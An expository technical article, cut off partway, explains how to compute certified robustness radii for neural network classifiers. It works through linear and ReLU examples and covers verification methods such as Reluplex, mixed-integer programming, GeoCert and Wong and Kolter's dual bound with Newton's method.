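# Finding the Largest Certified Perturbation Radius of a Classifier Input

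## What a certified radius measures

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the ten digits. When the classifier is a neural network, a change too small for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle". Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input an adversarial example.

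A certified radius is a proven lower bound on how far an input must move before the classifier's prediction changes. No perturbation up to that size can change the prediction, whatever method an attacker uses. The true distance may be larger, but nobody can compute it for large networks, so the practical task is to find the largest radius that can be proved.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x). It predicts the class c with the highest score. Its margin over a rival class j is the difference f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. A digit classifier has ten classes, so each prediction has nine margins.

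A perturbation δ adds a positive or negative amount to each number in the input x. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) therefore has size 0.4 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.7 in ℓ1. The perturbation radius ε caps the size, and the inputs within ε of x form a ball. For inputs of two numbers, the ball is a square in ℓ∞, a circle in ℓ2 and a diamond in ℓ1 (Li, Xie and Li, *SoK*, 2020).

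Radii in different norms are not comparable. An image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. The choice of norm also determines what kind of change counts as small. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) observes that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbations change every feature slightly, while the smallest ℓ1 perturbations concentrate on a few features, in the extreme case on one.

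### Three radii and their order

The exact radius ε* is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest distortion among all adversarial examples of x. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead use critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which the prediction provably stays correct. They note that, in theory, the two quantities differ by an indistinguishably small amount.

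An attack radius is the size of a perturbation that somebody has found and that does change the prediction. A certified radius is one at which somebody has proved that no perturbation of that size or smaller changes it. The three always stand in the same order:

certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ attack radius

Both inequalities follow from the definitions. The exact radius is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. An attack produces one adversarial example, whose distance must be at least the exact radius. A proof at radius r rules out every adversarial example within r, so the exact radius must be greater than r. Neither step assumes anything about the network or the quality of the attack or proof.

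*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that a failed attack at radius ε does not show that the model is safe there. Similarly, a proof can fail at a radius where the model is safe, because the proof method is too weak.

The exact radius lies between the certified radius and the attack radius. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far a strong attack overshoots the exact radius on a small MNIST network, using a solver that can find the nearest adversarial example. In the 38 of 90 cases where the solver finished, the attack's ℓ∞ radius averaged 0.042 and the proved minimum averaged 0.038, although in many individual cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019)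 reports a much wider gap between proofs and attacks, with certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than attack radii on ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary training or with training on adversarial examples. That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from attacks overshooting the exact radius and how much from proofs falling short of it. The modest overshoot that Carlini and colleagues measured suggests that most of it comes from the proofs, though the networks were not the same.

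### The search problem

Fix a rival class j and a radius ε, and let m_j(ε) be the lowest margin over j that any perturbation of size at most ε can produce:

m_j(ε) = minimum of f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The prediction is robust at ε exactly when m_j(ε) is positive for every rival j. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so the worst margin never rises as ε grows. Robustness at one radius therefore implies robustness at every smaller radius. As ε increases from zero, the true answer switches once, from robust to not robust, at ε*.

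Computing m_j(ε) is the hard part, because for most classifiers the minimisation is non-convex: it can have many local low points, and finding one does not show that it is the lowest. Methods that scale compute a certificate function J_j(ε) instead, a number that is guaranteed not to exceed m_j(ε). If J_j(ε) ≥ 0 for every rival, no perturbation within ε can push a rival ahead of the predicted class. (Li and colleagues ask for a strictly positive value. The two conventions differ only over exact ties.) Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write the search for a radius as an optimisation problem:

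maximize ε subject to J_j(ε) ≥ 0 for every rival class j

Any ε that satisfies the constraint is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class ties with another class. Wong and Kolter note that the bound holds whether or not the prediction is correct. A large certified radius for a misclassified image means that no perturbation within that radius changes the wrong prediction.

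An inner computation bounds the worst margin at a fixed ε, and an outer search adjusts ε. Since J_j is only a lower bound, it can drop below zero while the true worst margin is still positive, making the certified radius smaller than the exact one. A computed bound may also increase with ε, even though the true worst margin cannot.

### Linear classifiers need no search

Suppose that every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, f_j(x) = w_j · x + b_j. Write v = w_c − w_j for the difference between the weights of the predicted class and those of the rival, and m for the margin at x. A perturbation δ changes the margin by v · δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit each number in the input can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the most damaging perturbation moves each one by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the margin. The total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values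 in v, which is ε‖v‖₁. The worst margin is then m − ε‖v‖₁, a straight line in ε, and it reaches zero at

ε* = m / ‖v‖₁

With v = (3, −1) and m = 2, the worst margin is 2 − 4ε, so the radius is 0.5. In the perturbation (−0.5, 0.5), the first coordinate lowers the margin by 1.5 and the second lowers it by 0.5, which gives the two classes equal scores.

For other norms the argument is the same, with a different norm of v in the denominator, known as the dual norm.

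| Limit on the perturbation | Norm of v in the formula | Exact radius | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, equal to 4 | 0.50 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2, about 3.16 | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞, equal to 3 | 0.67 | (−0.67, 0) |

With several rivals, the exact radius is the smallest of the radii for the individual rivals. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a third class with a margin of 1.5 and a weight difference of (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the class with the larger margin is still closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the inputs that share a label as a polyhedron, and the radius as the distance from x to its closest face.

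The formula assumes that the input can move freely, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which excludes part of the ball. Excluding these perturbations can only increase the exact radius or leave it unchanged, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound. Hein and Andriushchenko also give a refined version for inputs restricted to that range.

### Why a ReLU network has no such formula

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of a ReLU network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a ReLU to each result, except the last layer, which outputs its sums as the class scores. As long as every unit stays on the same side of zero, the network is a single linear function. A perturbation can push a unit across zero, and the network then computes a different linear function.

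The linear formula can overestimate the radius even for a classifier with one input number and two classes. Suppose class A scores 2 + x and class B scores 7 · max(0, x − 1). At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 0, so the prediction is A with a margin of 2. The unit max(0, x − 1) is off there, so the margin is 2 + x and the linear formula gives a radius of 2 / 1 = 2. To the left, the margin reaches zero at x = −2. To the right, the unit switches on at x = 1, and the margin becomes 9 − 6x, which reaches zero at x = 1.5. The exact radius is therefore 1.5, and the linear formula's radius of 2 is a false guarantee.

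An attack that follows the slope downhill from x = 0 goes left and finds the adversarial examples just past −2, missing the closer ones. Carlini and colleagues traced their attack's worst results to the same cause. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled at a worse one.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts the units for a given ball into those that are always on, always off, or could be either. The toy unit is off for every radius up to 1 and uncertain beyond it. Each uncertain unit can double the number of on-off patterns, and each pattern has its own linear function. Carlini and colleagues used a network with 24 units in each hidden layer, so one layer allows up to 2²⁴ patterns, about 16.8 million. The exact radius is the smallest distance over all the patterns that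 the ball can reach. Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a given radius is NP-complete.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Verifiers are programs that attempt the proof at a fixed radius, and they differ in how they treat the uncertain units. An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains all of them. If the prediction holds everywhere in the relaxation, it holds for the network. Otherwise the verifier has proved nothing, which *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state.

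Interval arithmetic, which bounds each quantity in the network separately, is the relaxation that requires the least computation, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). In the toy classifier, at a radius ε above 1, class A scores at least 2 − ε and class B at most 7(ε − 1). The certificate function is the difference between these bounds, J(ε) = 9 − 8ε, which reaches zero at the certified radius of 1.125. The bound is loose because class A has its lowest score at the left end of the interval and class B its highest at the right end, so no single input produces both. The exact radius is 1.5, and the attack radius is 2, or slightly more if a tie does not count as a change.

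Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes as a framework built around incomplete bounds. The verifier first bounds the whole ball. If that bound doesn't prove robustness, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a chosen unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. At ε = 1.4, the interval bound for the toy classifier is 9 − 11.2 = −2.2, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. With the unit off, the margin is at least 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. With the unit on, it is at least 9 − 8.4 = 0.6. Both margins are positive, so the classifier is robust at 1.4, well beyond the interval method's limit.

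A complete verifier is guaranteed to give an answer only if it has enough time, so under a time limit it can end without one, just as an incomplete verifier can. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, which limits each benchmark to six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per query for a set of 100. A tool can prove the property or return a counterexample, and it scores nothing if it runs out of time or gives no verdict. A query that ends without an answer sets no upper bound on the exact radius.

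Rounding can also affect the reported radius, because the worst margin is close to zero near the exact radius and small errors in computer arithmetic can change its sign. Ladner and colleagues explain that a mathematically valid counterexample near the decision boundary may produce different results in a verifier and in the reference software that checks it. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival tool that claims a proof. A search for the largest certified radius can lead to queries this close to the boundary, especially with a complete verifier, so the last digits of a reported radius are less reliable than the first.

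## Bisection with exact solvers, 2017 to 2019

A complete verifier determines whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's prediction. Bisection repeats this check at different radii to narrow down the smallest distance at which the prediction changes. The result changes only once as the radius grows, so a proof of robustness at one radius means that this distance is larger, and a counterexample means that it is at most that radius.

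### The algorithm and its query count

The search maintains a bracket, the interval between the largest radius known to pass and the smallest known to fail.

1. Set the lower end to 0 and the upper end to the size of an adversarial example that an attack has found.
2. Run the verifier at the midpoint of the bracket.
3. After a proof, raise the lower end to the midpoint.
4. After a counterexample, lower the upper end to the counterexample's own size, which is at most the midpoint.
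5. Stop once the bracket is no wider than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 2.

At the end, the lower end is a certified radius and the upper end is an attack radius.

Every query at least halves the bracket, so a bracket of width W shrinks to W / 2ⁿ or less after n queries. To reach a tolerance τ, the search needs at most the first whole number n with

n ≥ log₂(W / τ)

For a starting bracket of width 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.001, the ratio is 400 and its base-2 logarithm is about 8.64, so nine queries are enough. Each additional decimal digit of precision takes three or four more queries, and doubling the width of the starting bracket adds one.

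The formula assumes that every counterexample lies at the full distance of the midpoint, which is the case that shrinks the bracket least. Take the one-input classifier from the previous section, where the adversarial examples for the input 0 lie below −2 and above 1.5. Suppose an attack has found the adversarial example −2.4, so the bracket runs from 0 to 2.4. The first query, at 1.2, ends in a proof, which raises the lower end to 1.2. The second, at 1.8, ends in a counterexample, which could be any number above 1.5 and up to 1.8. If the verifier returns 1.6, the upper end drops to 1.6 instead of 1.8, and the bracket is 0.4 wide instead of 0.6. Reaching a tolerance of 0.001 then takes nine more queries instead of ten.

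### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a complete verifier that made such queries possible on networks with hundreds of ReLUs. The verifier is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. For a robustness query, the constraints require that the input lie within the radius, that the outputs be those the network computes from it, and that the prediction change. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists certifies the radius.

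The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle everything in this problem except the ReLUs. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs the violations one by one, although repairing one can cause another. In the experiments, the solver split a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs to the same unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough, because the tighter bounds that followed determined whether each of the others was on or off.

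Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of the system used 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five possible advisories to the aircraft. For robustness, Katz and colleagues took one of these networks and tested five inputs at five fixed ℓ∞ radii. The results for three of the inputs were:

| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
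| 0.01 | proof, 57 s | proof, 1 s | proof, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 s | proof, 53 s | proof, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proof, 99 s | proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proof, 436 s | proof, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proof, 863 s | proof, 14,560 s |

The exact radius of point 1 lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Points 3 and 5 are robust at 0.1, the largest radius in the table, so their exact radii are larger than that. Katz and colleagues remarked that binary search could narrow such intervals to any precision.

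These times show why the number of queries is a poor guide to how long a search takes. For point 5, a tenfold increase in the radius raised the proof time from 6 seconds to about four hours. In a larger ball, more ReLUs can be either active or inactive, and a proof has to cover all the resulting cases. A counterexample can end a query early. At point 1, the solver found one at radius 0.05 in 24 seconds, but took 609 seconds to prove that there was none at 0.025.

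The proofs also depend on floating-point arithmetic. The implementation checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct. The algorithm remains in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) draws on it in a framework for verifying convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition.

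### Provably minimal adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues ran the full bisection with Reluplex, in a paper first titled *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and an accuracy of 97%. For each of ten images, they searched separately for the nearest adversarial example classified as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 searches per norm. Each search started from an adversarial example found by a strong attack and stopped at a tolerance of 0.001. They reported the upper end of each bracket because they wanted the adversarial example itself. The certified radius for an image is the smallest lower end among its nine brackets.

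The ℓ1 searches were much harder than the ℓ∞ searches. On the ordinary network, only 6 of the 90 ℓ1 searches finished, compared with 38 in ℓ∞. Reluplex had no built-in way to measure ℓ1 distance, so Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value as |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. This added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, several times as many as the network itself contained. The ℓ1 searches also started with wider brackets. The attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 7.551 in ℓ1 and 0.063 in ℓ∞, for which the formula gives 13 and 6 queries, respectively.

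The method could also test a defence without relying on any particular attack. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training, but the network might resist only the attacks that its developers tried. Carlini and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a normally trained one on the 35 ℓ∞ cases in which both searches finished. Adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but reduced the distance in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

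That factor probably overstates the typical gain, because the finished searches were not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so the solver tended to finish where an adversarial example was close. Counting each unfinished search at the smallest distance it had found gives averages of 0.061 and 0.203 over all 90 cases, a factor of 3.3. This ratio is also inexact, because the distances from unfinished searches are only upper bounds.

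More searches finished on the adversarially trained network, 81 of 90 in ℓ∞ and 64 of 90 in ℓ1. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer of its ReLUs switched between the original image and the adversarial example, but they found no significant difference and did not determine why more searches finished.

### Why the queries are hard

Bisection adds only a few queries, so the difficulty of finding the exact radius lies in answering each one. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output satisfying given linear conditions is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

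A ReLU network can imitate this problem. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results. With n clauses, the total reaches n only when the input satisfies every clause. Extra ReLUs force each input close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier for such networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one. Checking a proposed counterexample, by contrast, takes a single run of the network.

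Weng and colleagues proved that certifying a guaranteed fraction of the exact radius is also hard, at least in ℓ1. Their approximation ratio is the exact radius divided by the certified one. Unless P = NP, which would make every problem with quickly checkable solutions quickly solvable, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so if this result about large n applies at that size, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to certify even a ninth of the exact radius.

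The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that 3-SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm. If it is true, then for some fixed c between 0 and 1, even an algorithm with running time 2 to the power o(nᶜ) cannot achieve that ratio. Both results concern the worst network of each size, so methods such as the fast incomplete bounds in the same paper may still do much better on the networks people train.

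### Making the distance the objective

Bisection fixes the radius before each query. An optimiser can instead directly minimise the distance from the input to a point where the prediction changes. For a ReLU network, this is a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers.

The whole numbers record which ReLUs are on. Let z be the value going into a ReLU, y the value coming out, and l and u known limits with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

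y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. The program minimises the ℓ∞ distance by minimising a variable ε that must be at least as large as the change to every pixel.

For the one-input classifier, the nearest tie is at a distance of 2 with the ReLU off and 1.5 with it on. The solver compares these two cases and returns the minimum, 1.5, without choosing a radius to test. With many ReLUs, the solver uses branch and bound to discard any group of cases that cannot contain a closer example than the best one found so far.

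*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) applied this idea to a whole class instead of a single image. Its program searches over both inputs and perturbations for the smallest perturbation, measured in the ℓ1 norm, of any input that the network assigns to the class with a required level of confidence. In the experiments, the perturbation had to bring at least two other classes level with or above the original one, which is more than a changed prediction requires.

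The bound depends heavily on the confidence requirement. In one small network, it rose from 0.15 to 1.27 when the probability of the class had to be 1.7 times that of every other class instead of 1.1 times. A network with 15 hidden units took at most 1.5 seconds. Networks with 70 hidden units, trained for a highway driving simulation, took between 86 seconds and 37 minutes with 360-way parallel computation. Cheng and colleagues say they sometimes had to set a high confidence level to make the problem manageable.

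Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, returned to single images and minimised the distance in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Much of their speed came from tighter limits l and u. If the limits show that a ReLU is always on or always off, it needs no whole-number variable. Their program computes rough limits first, then refines only those that might still show this. On small MNIST networks, it found minimal ℓ∞ distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from Weng and colleagues' paper and were measured on a different machine, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

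The exact distances also showed how much incomplete verifiers underestimate the true minimum distance. In ℓ∞, the best certified lower bound was less than half the true minimum. On these networks at least, weak proofs account for much of the gap between certified radii and attack radii.

Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs, but at a fixed radius and after training designed to make proofs easier. The number of uncertain ReLUs affected the running time more than the total number of ReLUs. For two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, verification at a radius of 0.1 took 3.5 seconds per image in the network with about 121 uncertain ReLUs on average, and 136 seconds in the one with about 546.

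### GeoCert

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, found the exact radius by geometry. The on-off patterns of the ReLUs divide the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Jordan and colleagues proved that the regions fit together without partial overlaps, so that neighbouring regions meet along a complete shared face. Their algorithm, GeoCert, uses this structure to expand a ball outward from the input:

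1. Compute the distance from the input to each side of the region that contains it, including any part of the decision boundary, and put the sides in a queue ordered by distance.
2. Remove the nearest side from the queue.
3. If that side is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise cross into the region behind it, add that region's sides to the queue, and return to step 2.

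In the one-input classifier, the region around 0 has two sides, the decision boundary at −2 and the point at 1 where the ReLU switches on. The algorithm crosses the nearer side, at 1, and finds another piece of the decision boundary at 1.5. That piece is the nearest side left in the queue, so the search ends with the correct radius, 1.5. The boundary at −2, which led the gradient attack to the wrong answer in the previous section, is still in the queue.

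The distance at the front of the queue is a certified radius at every stage, and it only increases. Each distance calculation is a linear program in ℓ∞ and a quadratic program in ℓ2, and standard solvers handle both efficiently. The basic algorithm is slow when there are many regions, because it must visit every region that the final ball touches. Jordan and colleagues reduced the number of regions visited by using an upper limit on how fast the margins can change. Where the margin is large, the decision boundary must be far away, so the algorithm can postpone regions in that direction. The limit also gives the algorithm a certified radius above zero from the start.

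On 128 MNIST images and two networks trained to distinguish ones from sevens, GeoCert and the mixed-integer method found the same average distances. The mixed-integer method was faster in every comparison. In ℓ∞, it took 0.9 seconds on one network and 0.7 on the other, while GeoCert took 1.3 and 4.0.

### When direct optimisation beats repeated queries

The main argument against bisection is that it repeats its hardest work. In the example with a width of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.001, the last five of the nine queries fall within an interval 0.025 wide. These queries check almost identical balls, so a verifier that starts afresh each time explores nearly the same cases five times. Direct minimisation only has to show once that no adversarial example lies closer than the best one found.

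*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents MarabouOpt, an optimiser built on this argument. It extends Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm. Marabou stops at the first counterexample, but MarabouOpt records it as the best so far and continues, dropping any branch whose linear relaxation shows that it cannot contain a better one. In the paper's experiments, MarabouOpt was faster than bisection with an off-the-shelf verifier. It was faster than the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues on some problems and slower on others.

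Fixed-radius queries have their own advantage, which is that they confine the input to a particular ball from the start, and this narrows the limits on every ReLU. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits without using the ball, the mean time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation shared by all images. A direct minimisation starts without a ball, but an attack radius can supply one, and Jordan and colleagues restrict GeoCert's search in this way. The case for direct optimisation is therefore strongest when the network is small enough for a run to finish, an attack has already come close to the exact radius, and the user wants high precision.

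If a run cannot finish, the useful result is the largest radius proved so far. Jordan and colleagues compared methods on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, giving each method five minutes per image, which was too little for either exact method to finish. On the five images they list, GeoCert certified ℓ2 radii between 1.36 and 2.50, while the mixed-integer method certified 1.0 or 2.0. Part of that difference arose because they ran the mixed-integer method only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have certified 2.25, for example. Testing a radius between the last success and the next doubling might have reduced the difference.

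## Newton's method on a convex bound, 2017 to 2018

Exact solvers often ran out of time on networks with fewer than a hundred ReLUs. In a paper posted in November 2017 and last revised in June 2018, Wong and Kolter instead computed a lower bound on the worst margin, which they could do for networks with thousands of ReLUs. Because a computer can evaluate and differentiate this bound, they could search for the largest certified radius with Newton's method, which uses a function's slope to estimate where it reaches zero.

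### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

The mixed-integer program in the previous section describes each uncertain ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a may instead take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints on the ReLU's input z and output y then reduce to three:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

As before, ℓ and u are the lower and upper limits on z, with ℓ negative and u positive. On a graph of y against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph between ℓ and u forms the two lower sides, and the upper side joins its ends. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this graph. A unit that is always on or always off within the ball needs no triangle, because its output is a linear function of its input.

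Replacing every uncertain ReLU in this way makes all the constraints linear, so finding the lowest margin is a linear program. Since the program is a relaxation, its minimum never exceeds the true lowest margin.

Solving that program exactly would still take too long, because finding the tightest limits ℓ and u that this relaxation can give requires two linear programs for every ReLU beyond the first hidden layer. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, of which 1,668 lie beyond the first hidden layer, so one image requires 3,336 linear programs. A search would have to repeat them at each radius.

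### One backward pass in place of a linear program

Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual, a second program that maximises. The value of the dual at any point satisfying its constraints is at most the minimum of the original program, so any such point gives a valid lower bound, and solving the dual gives the best one. Wong and Kolter instead pick a single point by a fixed rule and evaluate the dual there.

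They showed that the points of this dual can be computed by a network that runs backwards through the original one, with the same weights. Number the layers from 1 for the input to k for the scores, and let W_i and b_i be the weights and constants that lead from layer i to layer i + 1. Let c be a vector with 1 for the predicted class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that multiplying it by the scores gives the margin. The backward pass has these steps:

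1. Set ν_k = −c.
2. For each layer i from k − 1 down to 1, compute ν̂_i = W_iᵀ ν_{i+1}, where ᵀ marks the transposed matrix.
3. In each hidden layer, turn ν̂_i into ν_i. Multiply an entry by 1 if its ReLU is always on and by 0 if it is always off. For an uncertain ReLU, multiply a positive entry by u / (u − ℓ) and a negative entry by a number α between 0 and 1.

The sign of an entry shows how its ReLU affects the margin. If the entry is positive, a larger ReLU output lowers the margin, so the bound must use a high output, given by the upper side of the triangle, whose slope is u / (u − ℓ). If the entry is negative, a larger output raises the margin, so the bound must use a low output, given by a line y = αz. Any α between 0 and 1 is valid, because all these lines lie on or below the ReLU's graph.

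The certificate function is

J(ε) = − Σ ν_{i+1} · b_i − x · ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ_{i,j} max(0, ν_{i,j})

where the first sum runs over all the layers of weights and the last over all the uncertain ReLUs.

The formula extends the one for linear classifiers. The vector −ν̂₁ holds the weights of a linear function of the input, and −x · ν̂₁ is the function's value at x before adding constants. The sum over the b_i adds the network's biases, each scaled by its effect on the margin. As in the linear formula, ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the most that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can reduce this function. For ℓ2 perturbations, the ℓ2 norm of ν̂₁ replaces the ℓ1 norm.

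Only the last term has no counterpart in a linear classifier. The upper side of the triangle is the line y = s(z − ℓ), where s = u / (u − ℓ). At z = 0 this line has the value −sℓ, while the true ReLU output is zero. Assuming this extra output reduces the margin wherever a larger output is harmful. Since ℓ is negative, the term is negative or zero. If no ReLU is uncertain over the ball, the term is zero and J(ε) equals the true worst margin.

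### The fixed slope and the limits on each layer

The best values of α differ from one network, input and rival to another, and finding them would require an optimisation. Wong and Kolter set

α = u / (u − ℓ)

for every uncertain ReLU. The line below the ReLU's graph is then parallel to the line above it, and the backward pass multiplies an entry by the same number whatever its sign. The pass becomes a sequence of matrix multiplications, so a program can compute the bounds for many quantities at once.

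Those quantities include the limits ℓ and u, which the bound needs before it can classify a ReLU as on, off or uncertain. In the first hidden layer, the value going into unit j is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the linear formula gives its exact range:

(W₁x + b₁)_j ± ε × (sum of the absolute weights leading into unit j)

For the second hidden layer, the algorithm treats each unit's incoming value as the output of a shorter network and applies the same dual bound to it. Choosing c to select the value gives the lower limit ℓ, and using −c instead gives −u, the negative of the upper limit. The algorithm then uses the second layer's limits to bound the third, and continues in this way up to the scores. The computation can grow with the square of the number of hidden units, because each unit's limits depend on the uncertain units in all the earlier layers.

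Interval arithmetic could also supply the limits. In the first hidden layer it gives the same limits as the dual bound, but Wong and Kolter found its bounds extremely loose for networks with several layers. The dual bound is tighter because it carries the weights back to the input, where opposing effects of the same pixel can cancel.

The one-input classifier from the first section shows the difference. Its margin at the input 0 is 2 + x − 7 · max(0, x − 1). Interval arithmetic certified a radius of only 1.125. For a radius above 1, the ReLU's incoming value lies between −1 − ε and ε − 1, and the upper side of the triangle has slope (ε − 1) / (2ε). Substituting that line for the ReLU gives a linear function of x, whose minimum over the ball is

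J(ε) = 2 − ε up to ε = 1.4, and 9 − 6ε beyond

This reaches zero at 1.5, the exact radius. Relaxing the single uncertain ReLU does not reduce the certified radius here, but the errors from relaxing many ReLUs can add up and reduce it substantially.

### Every place where the radius enters

The formula for J contains ε explicitly only in the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, but nearly everything else also depends on the radius. A larger ε widens the limits on the first hidden layer, which widens the limits on every later layer. Wider limits make more ReLUs uncertain. They also change the slope u / (u − ℓ) of each ReLU that is already uncertain, which changes the entries of ν in all the layers before it, including ν̂₁. The limit ℓ also appears in the last term. A search therefore has to recompute the limits at each new radius and cannot treat ‖ν̂₁‖₁ as a constant.

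Wong and Kolter used random networks with two inputs and two outputs, which are small enough to plot the relaxation against the full set of outputs that the network can produce. At small radii, the two sets almost coincided. At larger radii, the relaxation was much bigger, because more ReLUs were uncertain and each could take a wider range of values. J therefore falls as a search tries larger radii, both because the true worst margin shrinks and because the bound gets looser.

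### Newton's update

Finding the largest certified radius means maximising ε while keeping J at or above zero for every rival class, as described in the first section. Wong and Kolter state that the certificate is monotone in ε, never rising as the radius grows, and that Newton's method can therefore solve this problem efficiently. A later section examines whether the monotonicity claim holds.

For a single rival, Newton's method starts at some radius ε and computes J(ε) and the slope J′(ε). It then follows the tangent line, the straight line that touches the curve there, to the point where that line reaches zero:

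new ε = ε − J(ε) / J′(ε)

If J is positive and falling, the quotient is negative and the radius increases. If J is negative, the radius decreases. Each step starts from the radius the previous step produced, and the method stops when the steps become smaller than a chosen tolerance.

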